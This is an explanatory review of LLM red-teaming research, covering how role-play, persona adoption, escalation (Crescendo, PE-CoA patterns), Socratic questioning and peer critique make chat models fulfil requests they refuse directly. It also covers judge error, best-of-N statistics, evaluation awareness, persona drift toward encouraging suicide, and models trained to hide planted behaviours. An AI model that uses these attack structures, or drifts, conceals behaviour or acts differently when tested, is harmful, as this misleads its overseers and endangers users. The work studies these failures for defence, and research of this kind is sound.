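# Which conversational structures reveal the most hidden failures in language models

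## Conversational structures, hidden failures and how they are measured

Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. For large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, this mostly means talking to them. A tester, either a person or another model, sends messages to the target model and looks for replies that its developer meant to prevent. Current models usually refuse a forbidden request made directly in one message, but they sometimes comply when the request arrives inside a story, late in a long conversation, or after another model has criticised the refusal.

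A conversational structure is who speaks in what role, in what order, and over how many turns. It is separate from the tester's goal. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction by dividing an attack into a payload (the instruction the attacker wants the model to execute) and a trigger (the technique that helps persuade the model to execute it). Its triggers include role-play, but also ciphers and odd spellings, which change the text of a message but not the structure of the conversation.

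A model's failure rate can differ widely between single-turn tests (one message, one reply) and multi-turn tests, in which later messages build on earlier ones. Conley and Chang (2026) ran both kinds of test on 15 commercial models in *Proprietary Problems*. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.19% of the single-turn prompts and 11.16% of the multi-turn attacks, and GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% and 24.68%. Amazon's Nova models, however, failed less often in the multi-turn tests. Conley and Chang rightly describe their design as comparative rather than causal, since such gaps could come from the structure, the requests themselves, the number of tries or the scoring.

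### Three kinds of hidden failure

A hidden failure is unsafe or unintended behaviour that a model does not show when someone asks for it directly in a single message. The term covers three different things.

The most familiar hidden failure is harmful compliance, in which the model refuses a request and then fulfils it in another form. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave a definition in *Jailbroken* that is still useful: the attacker starts with a prompt P for something the developer trained the model to avoid, submits a modified prompt P′, and succeeds if the reply is on topic for P. They did not grade the replies for accuracy, so a useless answer could count as a success.

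A language model can imitate many characters, and developers train it to play a helpful assistant. Persona drift is a gradual departure from that character during a conversation, and it can happen without the user requesting anything forbidden. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, moved away from its assistant character over a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress and ended by encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts.

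The remaining kind is a trained behaviour that the model does not admit. Researchers study it by planting a fault, so they know what an audit should find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each given one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained not to confess it. These behaviours are "hidden" in a weaker sense, because an auditor can spot flattery, for example, in ordinary replies even though the model never admits to it. An auditing agent, another model, converses with the target to find its faults and ends with ten guesses. Its success rate depends heavily on how the fault was planted, so the results may not carry over to faults that nobody planted.

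### The formats, on one harmless example

Secrets are convenient for testing because nobody is harmed and success is easy to check. Gandalf, an online game studied by Pfister and colleagues, puts a password in the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it reads before the user's first message) and challenges players to coax it out. Players succeed when they enter the right password. The *Taboo* set-up in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) instead uses a model trained to give hints about a word without saying it. Suppose a model has to keep the word "gold" secret and declines when a user simply asks for it.

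In role-play, the tester asks the model to play a character in a fictional scene. For example, the model might speak the lines of an old treasure-keeper who is about to whisper the word to an apprentice. If the model says "gold", it does so as part of the keeper's dialogue.

Persona adoption gives the model a character, such as a butler who has never kept a secret, that it must maintain whatever the conversation turns to, even after a role-play scene would have ended. Lu and colleagues sort replies by how fully the model adopts the role: some take it on completely and never mention being an AI, some show some of its traits while still identifying as an AI, and some do not take it on. Many published figures combine role-play and persona adoption because the testers did not separate them. Cisco, where Conley and Chang work, counts the two as one family of strategies. A tester who poses as the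 person who chose the secret word is using a third structure, a claimed user identity, which changes who the user is supposed to be without changing the model's identity.

Escalation moves from harmless questions towards the real objective in small steps. For example, a user trying to extract a secret word might ask whether it is a thing or an idea, then whether it is a metal, then how many letters it has. Each answer reveals little, but it stays in the conversation as a precedent for the next. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (Nihal, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes five escalation patterns with fixed stages. One moves from sharing a personal experience to relating to it to making a request, and another from a concept to its application to its implementation. A third builds up a hypothetical scenario, so escalation and role-play can occur in the same conversation, and a success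 then can't be attributed to either alone.

Socratic questioning is a chain of questions that tests the reasons for a model's answers and their consistency. If the model is keeping a word secret, for example, the tester asks why it must stay secret, whether a hint would be acceptable, and how a hint that identifies the word differs from saying the word. Unlike an escalating tester, who wants each reply to come closer to the target, a Socratic tester can keep asking about the same contradiction until the model resolves it one way or the other.

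In peer critique, models judge, challenge or respond to one another's work. A second model might call the refusal unhelpful or defend it, and the target model then writes a new reply. Any objection comes from an apparent equal rather than a user who wants something.

The role a model speaks in can by itself affect whether it reveals a secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) took Taboo models, which are trained to hide a secret word such as "gold" or "moon", and had them write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Ordinary chat windows don't offer this option. They reasoned that secrecy training mainly affects what the model says as the assistant and may not hold when it writes as the user. This was among their most effective ways of getting secrets out.

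### Writing a conversation down

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write each reply as

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad H_{t-1} = \{(q_1, r_1), \ldots, (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\}.$$

M is the target model, q_t is the tester's message at turn t, and r_t is the model's reply. The history H_(t-1) contains all earlier messages and replies. It is empty on the first turn, which is the only turn in a single-turn test.

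The history includes the model's own replies, which a tester can influence but not write, and the model conditions its next reply on them. In this notation, persona adoption is an early message that stays in the history for the rest of the conversation. Escalation spreads one objective over q_1 to q_T. A Socratic question confronts the model with its earlier replies, and peer critique adds text that another model wrote. The notation also separates conversations that a tester plans in full beforehand from those in which the tester reads r_t before writing the next message. Only a tester who adapts in this way can exploit a concession that nobody foresaw.

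To measure the effect of conversational structure, an experimenter has to vary the sequence of turns while holding the objective and two other quantities constant.

### Judges and budgets

Somebody has to decide whether a reply counts as a failure. This is the judge, a person or more often a program. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as a function J that takes a reply and the original request and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test objectives, for which the judge finds a failure. Those two denominators give very different numbers. A common version, which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out, counts objectives. With n objectives and up to K replies to each,

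$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{at least one of the } K \text{ replies to objective } i \text{ has } J = 1\right].$$

On this count an attack that fails 49 times and works once scores the same as an attack that works at the first try.

K is part of the budget, which is the number of turns, retries and fresh starts a tester may use. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, a tester who meets a refusal can continue, reword the message and retry the turn, roll back to an earlier point, or give up. Rolling back gives the tester another try and also removes the refusal from the history. People use generous budgets too. In a randomised version of Gandalf, players sent 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions, nearly eight for each player at each level. When Zhang and colleagues gave five multi-turn methods equal budgets, several lost much of their lead.

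A judge's mistakes do not simply cancel out. Let α be the true rate of failure, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. For one reply per objective, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their worked example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured failure rates are still 60% and 46%. The judge produces the 60% rate if it catches 90% of the real failures and flags 30% of the safe replies, and the 46% rate if it catches 76% of the real failures and flags 16% of the safe replies.

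The same arithmetic applies when two formats are compared on one model. A judge that scores plain answers accurately may misread stories and count too many successes or too few. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack built on nested science-fiction scenes, and one of their automatic judges found no successes in 150 cases while another found 56. Without human labels for the individual replies, we can't tell which judge was wrong.

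### Why the number of attempts matters

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same message can bring a refusal now and an answer a minute later. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed at least once, even if the attack itself doesn't improve. With p = 10%, ten tries succeed at least once about 65% of the time, since 0.9^10 is roughly 0.35. Nguyen and colleagues give a starker example, in which ninety tries at p = 1% raise the chance to about 60%.

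Some failures are hidden only because they are rare, and finding them takes no special conversational structure. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and repeated each 100 times. By the stricter of the two judges they report for this test, half of the requests received at least one harmful answer. A fair test of a ten-turn conversation therefore compares it with ten separate direct requests as well as with one. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline for every new attack that is scored on the best of many tries.

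The formula assumes that every objective is equally hard. When difficulty varies, the format that leads at one number of tries may trail at another. Suppose format A always works on a fifth of the objectives and never on the others, while format B works one time in ten on all of them. With one try each, A leads by 20% to 10%, but with ten tries B reaches 65% and A stays at 20%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found such a reversal when they tested two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini. Simple random alterations of the text trailed the other method at one attempt and passed it by the fifteenth. They let p vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests on which no attack has succeeded after N tries then shrinks roughly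 as N^(−α), where α now stands for one of the curve's two parameters. When α is low, many requests have p close to 0, so this share falls slowly.

The assumption of independence fails as well. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a repeated-attempt figure is meaningful only if the attempts differ. If a model is set to give the same reply every time, a hundred attempts reveal no more than one. Attempts within a single conversation are not independent, because an earlier refusal stays in the history, where it may make the next refusal more likely, and an adaptive tester learns from it. For multi-turn formats, the formula gives a baseline for what repetition alone would yield, but it predicts the outcome of the conversation poorly.

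### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an ability to tell tests from real use, and separates it from a model's tendency to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer. When shown transcripts of both kinds, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Evaluation awareness can distort test results in either direction. A model may behave well because it identifies the scene as a test, or badly because it treats the scene as a simulation without consequences. An elaborate fictional set-up could plausibly look more like a test than a plain question does. If so, comparing formats would partly measure how artificial each one seems.

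Researchers have not settled how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separates what a model represents internally about a test from what it says or does about it, and the findings seem to divide along that line. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. It also cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who adjusted a model's internal activations during a test and made it behave as it did with real users. But Hua and colleagues had trained that model to act differently under test, so their result shows that the effect is possible, not how common it is.

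### Three explanations

In 2023, Wei and colleagues offered two explanations for why a conversation's structure matters even when the model can recognise the same request stated plainly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both.

One explanation is that helpfulness and safety compete. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a tester can make these aims conflict. Wei and colleagues asked models to begin their answers with a particular harmless phrase. Training discourages models from refusing such an instruction, and a refusal is an unlikely continuation once the model has written the phrase. GPT-4 then answered requests that it otherwise refused. The effect disappeared when the experimenters changed the phrase to "Hello!" On this account, a format works to the extent that it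 makes refusal conflict with the model's other aims, for instance by getting the model to accept a role or half finish a task. Extra turns that create no such conflict should add nothing. Making models larger should not solve the problem either, because the conflict comes from what developers train for.

The other answer is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than general training, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. Their clearest case was Base64, a way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read it, but their safety training had probably never included a harmful request written in it. That evidence comes from single messages, but Nihal and colleagues extend the argument to conversations. They argue that safety datasets consist mostly of direct, explicit requests and contain few conversations in which harm builds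 up over several turns. If they are right, the rarer a conversational structure is in safety training, the more dangerous it should be, however persuasive it is. Training a model on one structure should then protect it against that structure but not others. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* also predicts that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination.

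A later explanation is that the model leaves its assistant character and loses the safe habits that go with it. Lu and colleagues conclude that training moves a model towards that character but "only loosely tethers" it there. If so, failures should become more likely as the model moves further from the character, even when nobody has asked for anything forbidden. A long conversation about code should be harmless, while a shorter one about the user's despair or the model's own nature might not be. Lu and colleagues report this pattern from measurements inside three open models. Returning a model to its assistant character should also restore its usual behaviour, even if the conversation history stays the same.

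These accounts overlap, and a single successful prompt rarely shows which one is right. "DAN", a persona that ChatGPT users shared from the chatbot's early days, came with a dense list of instructions for playing the part. Wei and colleagues therefore classify it as a case of competing objectives, though it can just as naturally be seen as a departure from the assistant character. A persona with no instruction to comply would be a better test. If the model still failed, competition between helpfulness and safety would explain much less of the failure, while a change of character would explain it as well as before.

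## Large tests that compare formats side by side

Conley and Chang's May 2026 study for Cisco, cited above for its gap between single-turn and multi-turn results, also sorts its multi-turn attacks by format. It covers 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang gave each model the same 2,006 single-turn prompts, for a total of 30,090, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, or about 466 per model. They tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may add.

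### Five families of strategy

They divide the multi-turn attacks into five families: role-play and persona adoption; escalation, which they label "Crescendo"; reframing the request to seem more acceptable after each refusal; splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts; and ambiguity and misdirection. These labels mix conversational structure with wording. Reframing requires an earlier refusal, but an ambiguous request can also work in a single message.

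Of the format families, escalation had the lowest average success rate across models (20.04%) and role-play with persona adoption had the highest (29.89%). Within each family, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points. The choice of model therefore affected the success rate about eight times as much as the choice of family.

The average is also a poor guide to individual models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off and 73.35% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, but only 16.20% of the time against the median model, Claude Opus 4.6. If every model faced the same number of attacks, the first two accounted for nearly two fifths of all successes. A ranking of attack families over the whole group therefore depends heavily on which attacks work against those two weak models.

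The models' overall multi-turn rates span 80.41 points, so every family would show spreads this wide even if the families ranked in the same order on all 15 models. The spreads are therefore not evidence that each model has its own weak format. Showing that the best format depends on the model would require crossovers, where one family leads on one model and trails on another. Conley and Chang report variation between families on the more resistant models, but each model received only about 93 attacks per family, so a rate of 13% has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way.

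Other tests disagree on whether the order stays the same from model to model. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026) compares three attacks on five models from Google and OpenAI. On all five, its own multi-turn method ranked first, Crescendo second, and the old DAN persona last. But the test used only 12 tasks, so each counts for about eight percentage points, and the gap between the top two methods on Gemini 2.0 Flash was a single task.

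*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,053 dialogues of three to ten turns, which annotators had written using seven strategies. In a closer analysis of four of the better models, false arguments, inverted purposes (asking for something harmful as if to avoid it) and role-play were the most effective, and gradual changes of topic had very little effect. ChatGPT-4o resisted changes of topic but was noticeably weak against false arguments, while GLM4-9B and Yi-34B held up against all seven strategies. Because the annotators had written the dialogues against other models, the messages could not adapt to the model being tested, which probably weakens escalation more than role-play.

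Role-play ranks near the top in Cisco's results, in Cao and colleagues', and in a large single-turn test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, applying eleven attacks to the same 264 requests on eight open-weight models (models anyone can download). The two most successful groups were role-play and template attacks, and attacks that wrap the request in a format or schema. So it seems fairly believable that role-play has a modest lead on average, though each team defined the category differently.

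### Single messages against conversations

In Cisco's tests, eight of the 15 models moved by more than 15 points between single-turn and multi-turn results, five up and three down. The table includes all of these models except GPT-5.4.

| Model | Single-turn failure rate | Multi-turn failure rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
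| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

An earlier Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), tested eight open-weight models and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones on all eight. In its summary of the 2026 work, Cisco draws on both studies to call multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier". Every model did fail some multi-turn attacks, but the Nova models failed far fewer of them than of the single-turn prompts, so a multi-turn attack is not always stronger than a single-turn one.

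Conley and Chang don't say whether their single-turn and multi-turn tests pursued the same objectives, and what they do report suggests that they didn't. They gave all the models the same prompts, which makes the models comparable with one another but doesn't make the single-turn tests comparable with the multi-turn ones. They sort the single-turn results by types of content such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and the multi-turn results by categories such as murder, forest exploitation and prompt extraction. Success rates in the larger multi-turn categories ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, so a different mix of objectives could by itself move a model's total by tens of percentage points.

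Many of the single-turn prompts also used manipulation. The most successful kind, which Conley and Chang call "Imposter AI", worked 37.50% of the time. A high single-turn score may therefore mean that a model falls for such tricks, and a successful multi-turn attack doesn't prove that the model would have refused the same request if asked directly. So we can't tell how many of Cisco's multi-turn failures count as hidden under this report's definition.

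The unit of counting also differs. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 4.8 each. The published rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, which is usually lower than the share of conversations with at least one success. The margins of error are also calculated as if attacks were independent, but attacks in the same conversation may not be.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which labels the techniques people used in nine challenge tasks, shows how much the mix of objectives can distort a ranking. One task, in which the model had to keep to an arbitrary restriction, was so easy that 48% of attempts succeeded, which skewed the comparison. When that task was excluded, DAN was the most effective composite technique, at 31.8%.

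Studies that keep the objectives fixed still find effects in both directions, so Amazon's reversal may well be real. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same content in single-turn and multi-turn form and found similar average success rates, 21.0% and 24.1%. The results differed more for individual models. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation, while every attack that worked on GPT-3.5 as a conversation also worked as a single message.

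Maple and colleagues sent each request plainly and then in disguise. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised requests. These models may have recognised a familiar attack and refused it, or failed to understand the disguised request, or the automatic judges may have made mistakes. Maple and colleagues leave all three explanations open.

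### The reasoning switch and the limits of the Cisco data

The clearest contrast in Conley and Chang's data is between two configurations of the target model Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which reasons before it answers. On the same prompts and testing software, the multi-turn failure rate was 88.30% without reasoning and 43.47% with it. That difference of 44.83 points is more than four times the difference between the best and worst strategy families. The single-turn failure rate fell less, from 34.15% to 23.98%. This is only one model, and it is not known whether the two configurations differ in anything else, but the result is still a good reason to distrust any claim about a format that does not name the target's exact configuration.

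Conley and Chang report that their team deliberately included prompts with high success rates and made some sensitive topics especially hard. The resulting percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users would meet a failure. The selection could also affect the comparison between families. If the team had polished its role-play scripts more than its escalation scripts, role-play would lead for that reason alone. Conley and Chang took the success labels from existing records without rechecking them, and they give no error rates for the judging.

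Cisco also sells AI security. In its summary, it concludes that protection has to move outside the model and names its own product for this purpose. That interest is a reason for caution, but it does not explain the pattern of results, since the Nova figures are awkward for a company that wants to warn customers about multi-turn attacks.

### Five patterns with the same objectives

Nihal and colleagues used the same objectives for every format, a control that Conley and Chang do not describe. They tested their method, PE-CoA (Pattern Enhanced Chain of Attack), with 300 harmful objectives, 30 in each of ten categories. The 12 target models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparison between formats is still of interest.

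Each pattern is a fixed sequence of stages. The right-hand column gives the trained habit that Nihal and colleagues think the pattern exploits.

| Pattern | Stages | Supposed weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical or educational | Concept, application, implementation | Helpfulness in teaching |
| Personal experience | Sharing, relating, requesting | Empathetic replies |
| Hypothetical scenario | Set-up, development, application | Willingness to engage with fiction |
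| Information seeking | General, specific, implementation | Readiness to supply facts |
| Problem solving | Problem, analysis, solution | Drive to complete a task |

All five are forms of escalation, one of them with a fictional frame. None gives the model a lasting character or involves Socratic questioning or peer critique, so the study compares ways of escalating rather than formats in general.

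An automated tester runs each pattern. Vicuna-13B, an open model with few safety restrictions, drafts a chain of up to four messages that follows the stages. After each reply the program computes a score

$$E_p = \lambda\, E(O, r_t) + (1-\lambda)\, A(q_t, p, s), \qquad \lambda = 0.7.$$

E measures how close in meaning the reply r_t is to the objective O, and A measures how well the tester's message q_t fits the current stage s of pattern p. If the score improves, the program goes on to the next message. Otherwise it rewrites the message, goes back a turn or abandons the pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo judges whether the reply fulfils the objective, and the program runs for up to 20 rounds on each pattern.

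Nihal and colleagues derived the five patterns from successful attacks, and they also tested and rejected eight or nine others. Among the rejected patterns, commands from a supposed authority, such as a user posing as the model's developer, worked less than 2% of the time, appeals to urgency about 3%, flattery about 5%, and calling in a favour about 7%. A claimed user identity can still be effective. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), which tested attacks on newer models, presenting requests as AI safety research succeeded in the first turn 68% of the time. A colleague with a plausible purpose may be more convincing than a boss giving orders, but the two studies used different models and attack methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

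### Does each model have its own weak pattern?

Nihal and colleagues conclude that the most effective conversational pattern depends on the model. Information seeking worked best against Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The hypothetical scenario worked best against Gemini 1.5 Pro and three Llama models, and problem solving against DeepSeek-chat, Vicuna and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The technical pattern worked best against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and personal experience against Mistral 7B.

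The differences behind this list are small. The table shows six of the models, each with its range from lowest to highest average.

| Model | Range over five patterns | Range over ten harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 32.7–36.7% | 18.7–49.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.3–59.0% | 42.7–76.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.7–71.3% | 52.0–81.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.4–73.6% | 52.0–86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.0–76.2% | 65.3–81.3% |
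| DeepSeek-chat | 76.7–84.0% | 68.0–91.3% |

The five patterns scored nearly the same on most of the models. On Claude 3 Haiku, the best pattern beat the worst by 12 objectives out of 300, or four percentage points. If every pattern had the same 35% chance of success on each objective, luck alone would produce an average gap of about six points between the best and worst. A few models show wider gaps that are harder to attribute to luck, such as the nine points between the technical and information-seeking patterns on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

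Nihal and colleagues also ran the patterns on 50 especially toxic requests, and the most effective pattern changed for Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o-mini, but not for Claude 3 Haiku or Vicuna. Gemini was most vulnerable to personal experience (58%) and least vulnerable to the technical and information-seeking patterns (42% each), whereas on the 300 objectives the technical pattern ranked first and personal experience last. Either the rankings are partly noise or they depend on what the tester asks for, so a tester cannot rely on them to know which pattern a model is most vulnerable to.

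They also argue that models from one family inherit the same weaknesses, and for the Gemini models they report correlations above 0.9 for most combinations of pattern and category. The averages by pattern do not appear to be inherited, since the technical pattern was the least successful of the five on Gemini 1.5 Flash and the most successful on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models do tend to defend the same topics best. Physical harm was the best-defended category, or tied for it, in nine of the eleven models with a full breakdown. Similar defenses by topic could produce a high correlation even if the models had no shared response to conversational structure.

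The objective matters more than the pattern. In all eleven of those models, attack success rates have a wider range across harm categories than across patterns, usually several times wider. Newer models can be just as uneven across objectives. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* reports that its attacks on MiniMax M2 succeeded for 10% of the violence objectives and 70% of the privacy ones.

Nihal and colleagues also claim that how well a pattern works depends on the kind of harm. On Claude 3 Haiku, the hypothetical scenario succeeded for 60% of the harassment objectives and the technical pattern for 40%. For economic harm, the technical pattern did better, at 43.3% compared with 23.3% for the hypothetical scenario. Cisco's summary figures can't show this kind of reversal.

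However, each of those percentages is based on 30 objectives. The harassment result is 18 successes against 12. Nihal and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.05), but they give the 60% rate a margin of error of six points, when the usual formula for 30 objectives gives about 17. There are also ten possible pairs of patterns in each of ten categories, or 100 comparisons for every model, and some of these would look significant by chance. Their other main test compares disinformation (93.3%) with harassment (56.7%) under a single pattern on Gemini 1.5 Flash. That shows an effect of the category, but it doesn't test whether patterns and categories interact. Some interaction is likely, given how differently people discuss malware and harassment, but 30 objectives per combination are too few to show which patterns work best in which categories.

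### Five patterns or five tries?

Nihal and colleagues base their case that different formats find different faults largely on combined success rates. Against Claude 3 Haiku, the best single pattern had a success rate of 36.67%, but the rate rose to 75% when they counted an objective as achieved if any of the five patterns worked. Each pattern seems to achieve some objectives that the others miss.

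But five patterns are also five tries. If someone ran the best pattern five times, and the runs were independent with the same chance on every objective, the expected figure would be

$$1-(1-0.3667)^5 \approx 0.90.$$

That is higher than 75%, so the rise alone does not prove that the patterns find different faults. The patterns overlapped more than independent tries would, probably because some objectives are hard for every pattern, just as they would be hard for repeated runs of a single pattern.

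A small invented example shows how little is needed to match the result. Suppose that a fifth of the objectives never succeed, and that a single pattern works 46% of the time on the rest. One run then achieves about 37% of all objectives, and five runs achieve

$$0.8 \times (1-0.54^5) \approx 0.76.$$

The intermediate totals are also similar. One, two and three runs of this imaginary pattern would reach 37%, 57% and 67%. In the actual data, information seeking reached 37%, adding personal experience brought the total to 55%, and adding problem solving brought it to 65%.

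The test lacks a control in which one pattern, information seeking, is run five times on the same 300 objectives, with 20 rounds per run, and an objective counts if any run achieves it. A result near 75% would mean that varying the pattern had added nothing beyond repetition, while a result near 45% would be good evidence that the patterns reach different faults. The same control would help in comparing PE-CoA with its parent method, Chain of Attack. On the 50 toxic requests, PE-CoA raised success against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 58% to 90%, but the 90% again includes success with any of five patterns.

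Random retries of one strategy also add new successes, as in the invented example, so the many new successes from the second and third patterns don't show that the patterns are different strategies. Nihal and colleagues argue that they do, because failures from random variations of one strategy should overlap heavily. They also report that the correlation between patterns is below 0.4 for most pairs. If that refers to success on individual objectives, it doesn't show that the strategies differ either, because two runs of the one imaginary pattern above would correlate at only about 0.15.

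A better argument for varying the patterns is that each one had up to 20 rounds before it counted as a failure. The objectives that remained after 20 rounds of information seeking were presumably hard to achieve that way, so another 20 rounds might have gained little, whereas adding four new patterns doubled the total. If the rounds were nearly independent, it would be hard to explain that gain by repetition. But each round revises the chain from the last, so an unlucky start may spoil all 20, and a new run of the same pattern could then do nearly as well as a new pattern.

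Zhang and colleagues ran each of two multi-turn methods 15 times and measured how similar the messages were in meaning across runs, with 1 meaning identical. For one of the methods, Crescendo, the average similarity was about 0.78 against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.81 against GPT-4o. Repeats that similar are unlikely to behave like independent tries, so five runs of one pattern would probably fall short of 90%. But they also suggest that conversations that begin differently may converge as they approach the harmful objective, so five differently named patterns could end up more alike than their opening messages are.

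### Defences against one pattern

A better way to tell whether two patterns exploit the same weakness is to defend a model against one and test it against the other. Nihal and colleagues did this with three open models. One of their defences was fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The training set contained 150 harmful conversations in one pattern, each paired with a refusal, and 150 harmless conversations with the same structure, so that the model would not learn to refuse the structure itself.

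Training Vicuna against the information-seeking pattern cut that pattern's success rate on disinformation from 90% to 10%. The success rate of the hypothetical-scenario pattern, which the training had not covered, fell only from 96.7% to 76.7%. Repeated tries cannot produce this difference, which is the study's best evidence that the patterns are distinct to the model.

However, the protection did partly spread to the other four patterns. Averaged over the ten harm categories, the attack success rate in Vicuna fell by 55 points with the defended pattern and by 38 with the other four. The drops were 59 and 30 points in Mistral 7B, and 48 and 30 in Llama 3 8B, where the training covered personal experience. So between half and 70% of the benefit carried over. Nihal and colleagues write in their abstract that "defense to one pattern does not generalize to others", which overstates their results.

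The other two defences were less specific. Gradient-ascent unlearning, which trains the model away from harmful completions, cut information seeking in Vicuna by 55 points and the other patterns by 42. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting harmless text. SelfDefend, in which a second model screens each prompt, cut information seeking by 40 points and the other patterns by 30.

These results fit a weaker version of the mismatched generalization account, which holds that safety training covers too few kinds of input. Training on one structure protects best against that structure, but the model also learns something about the harmful objective that carries over to others. The five patterns are similar, which may make this transfer easier. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines a larger change in structure, from single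 messages to escalation, using a version of Llama 3 8B hardened with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts harmful output from inside the model. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the success of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated escalation still succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than against the original model. The two figures come from different objectives and judges, and the automatic judge sometimes disagreed with the experimenters' own definition of success. Still, scoring alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points, and a developer who had tested this defence only with single messages would have thought the problem nearly solved.

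## Gradual escalation under equal budgets and equal scoring

Researchers who study multi-turn attacks usually report that many turns reveal far more failures than one. *M2S* (2025) cites a success rate above 70% for people attacking over many turns, compared with single-digit rates for automated single-turn attacks on well-defended models. In *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) used the same program for both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Their attacking model, Grok-3-mini, disguised harmful requests from a public collection and sent them to Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded on 35% of the requests with a single turn and on 86% with up to five.

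The gap looks like an effect of conversation, but five turns also gave the attacker five tries. After each failure it read the reply, changed its approach and asked again, and the run ended at the first success. If a single message works 35% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.35)^5 \approx 0.88.$$

Repetition could therefore explain the whole gap, or less of it if the requests differ in difficulty. Reddy and colleagues did not test five separate single messages for each request, the control that would settle the matter. Their comparison is the kind that Chouldechova and colleagues call apples-to-oranges.

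### Five escalating methods on one test bench

MT-JailBench (Zhang et al.) divides each multi-turn attack into five components: an overall strategy, a way of writing messages, a way of rewriting messages that fail, a rule for when to continue, retry, restart or stop, and a judge. An experimenter can replace one component without changing the others.

They rebuilt five published methods in this form. All five approach the objective over several turns.

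| Method | How the conversation proceeds | When the attacker writes the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Starts harmlessly and builds each step on the conversation so far | During the conversation |
| X-Teaming | Follows a plan with a persona and a setting, adjusting it to the replies | During the conversation |
| Chain of Attack | Follows a chain of messages that runs from distant topics to close ones | Beforehand |
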